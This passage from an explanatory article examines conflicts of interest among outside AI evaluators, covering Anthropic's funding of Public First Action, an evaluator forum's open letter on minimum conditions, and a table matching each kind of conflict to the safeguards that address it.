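Anthropic funded the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI transparency rules and safeguards. Anthropic later said the group couldn't spend the gift on election advertisements. By October, Public First Action had spent about $24 million on the 2026 elections. More than half of that, $13.2 million, went to supporting Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. That was more than two and a half times what Epoch AI spent in all of 2025. Public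 First Action spent another $3.5 million supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

Anthropic is funding a campaign for laws that would probably create more work for evaluators such as METR. People who already think evaluators and companies are on the same side will see this as confirmation, even about evaluators that take no company money. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strong safety laws without a rich company behind it, ran out of money in 2025.

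### Which safeguards answer which conflict

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside groups that work inside AI companies. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and do no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also said that payment should never depend on the findings, and that each company should bring in several groups and let them report where they disagree.

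These conditions help with some conflicts much more than others.

| Conflict | What helps most | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| One donor supplies most of the money | Several funders with different concerns, and a public list with amounts | Funders may still agree about what matters |
| A company pays for a test of its own models | Early disclosure, and answers that the company can't see | Outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors |
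| The evaluator wants to be invited back | Editorial control, several evaluators, or a legal right of access | The company may prefer the gentlest evaluator |
| Staff used to work for the company, or hope to | Disclosure going back several years, and taking people off a project | Friendships and convictions |
| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | A ban, or at least disclosure | Past investments |

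Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is an example of the last conflict. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, the forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work. American heart specialists are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

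Open data helps with nearly all of these conflicts, because readers who can repeat the work don't need to trust the people who did it. If Epoch AI exaggerated the growth of training compute because Coefficient Giving wanted it to, anyone could check by downloading the database and recalculating the trend. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the evidence behind METR's November assessment in this way, so it matters much more there who paid and who was looking for a job.
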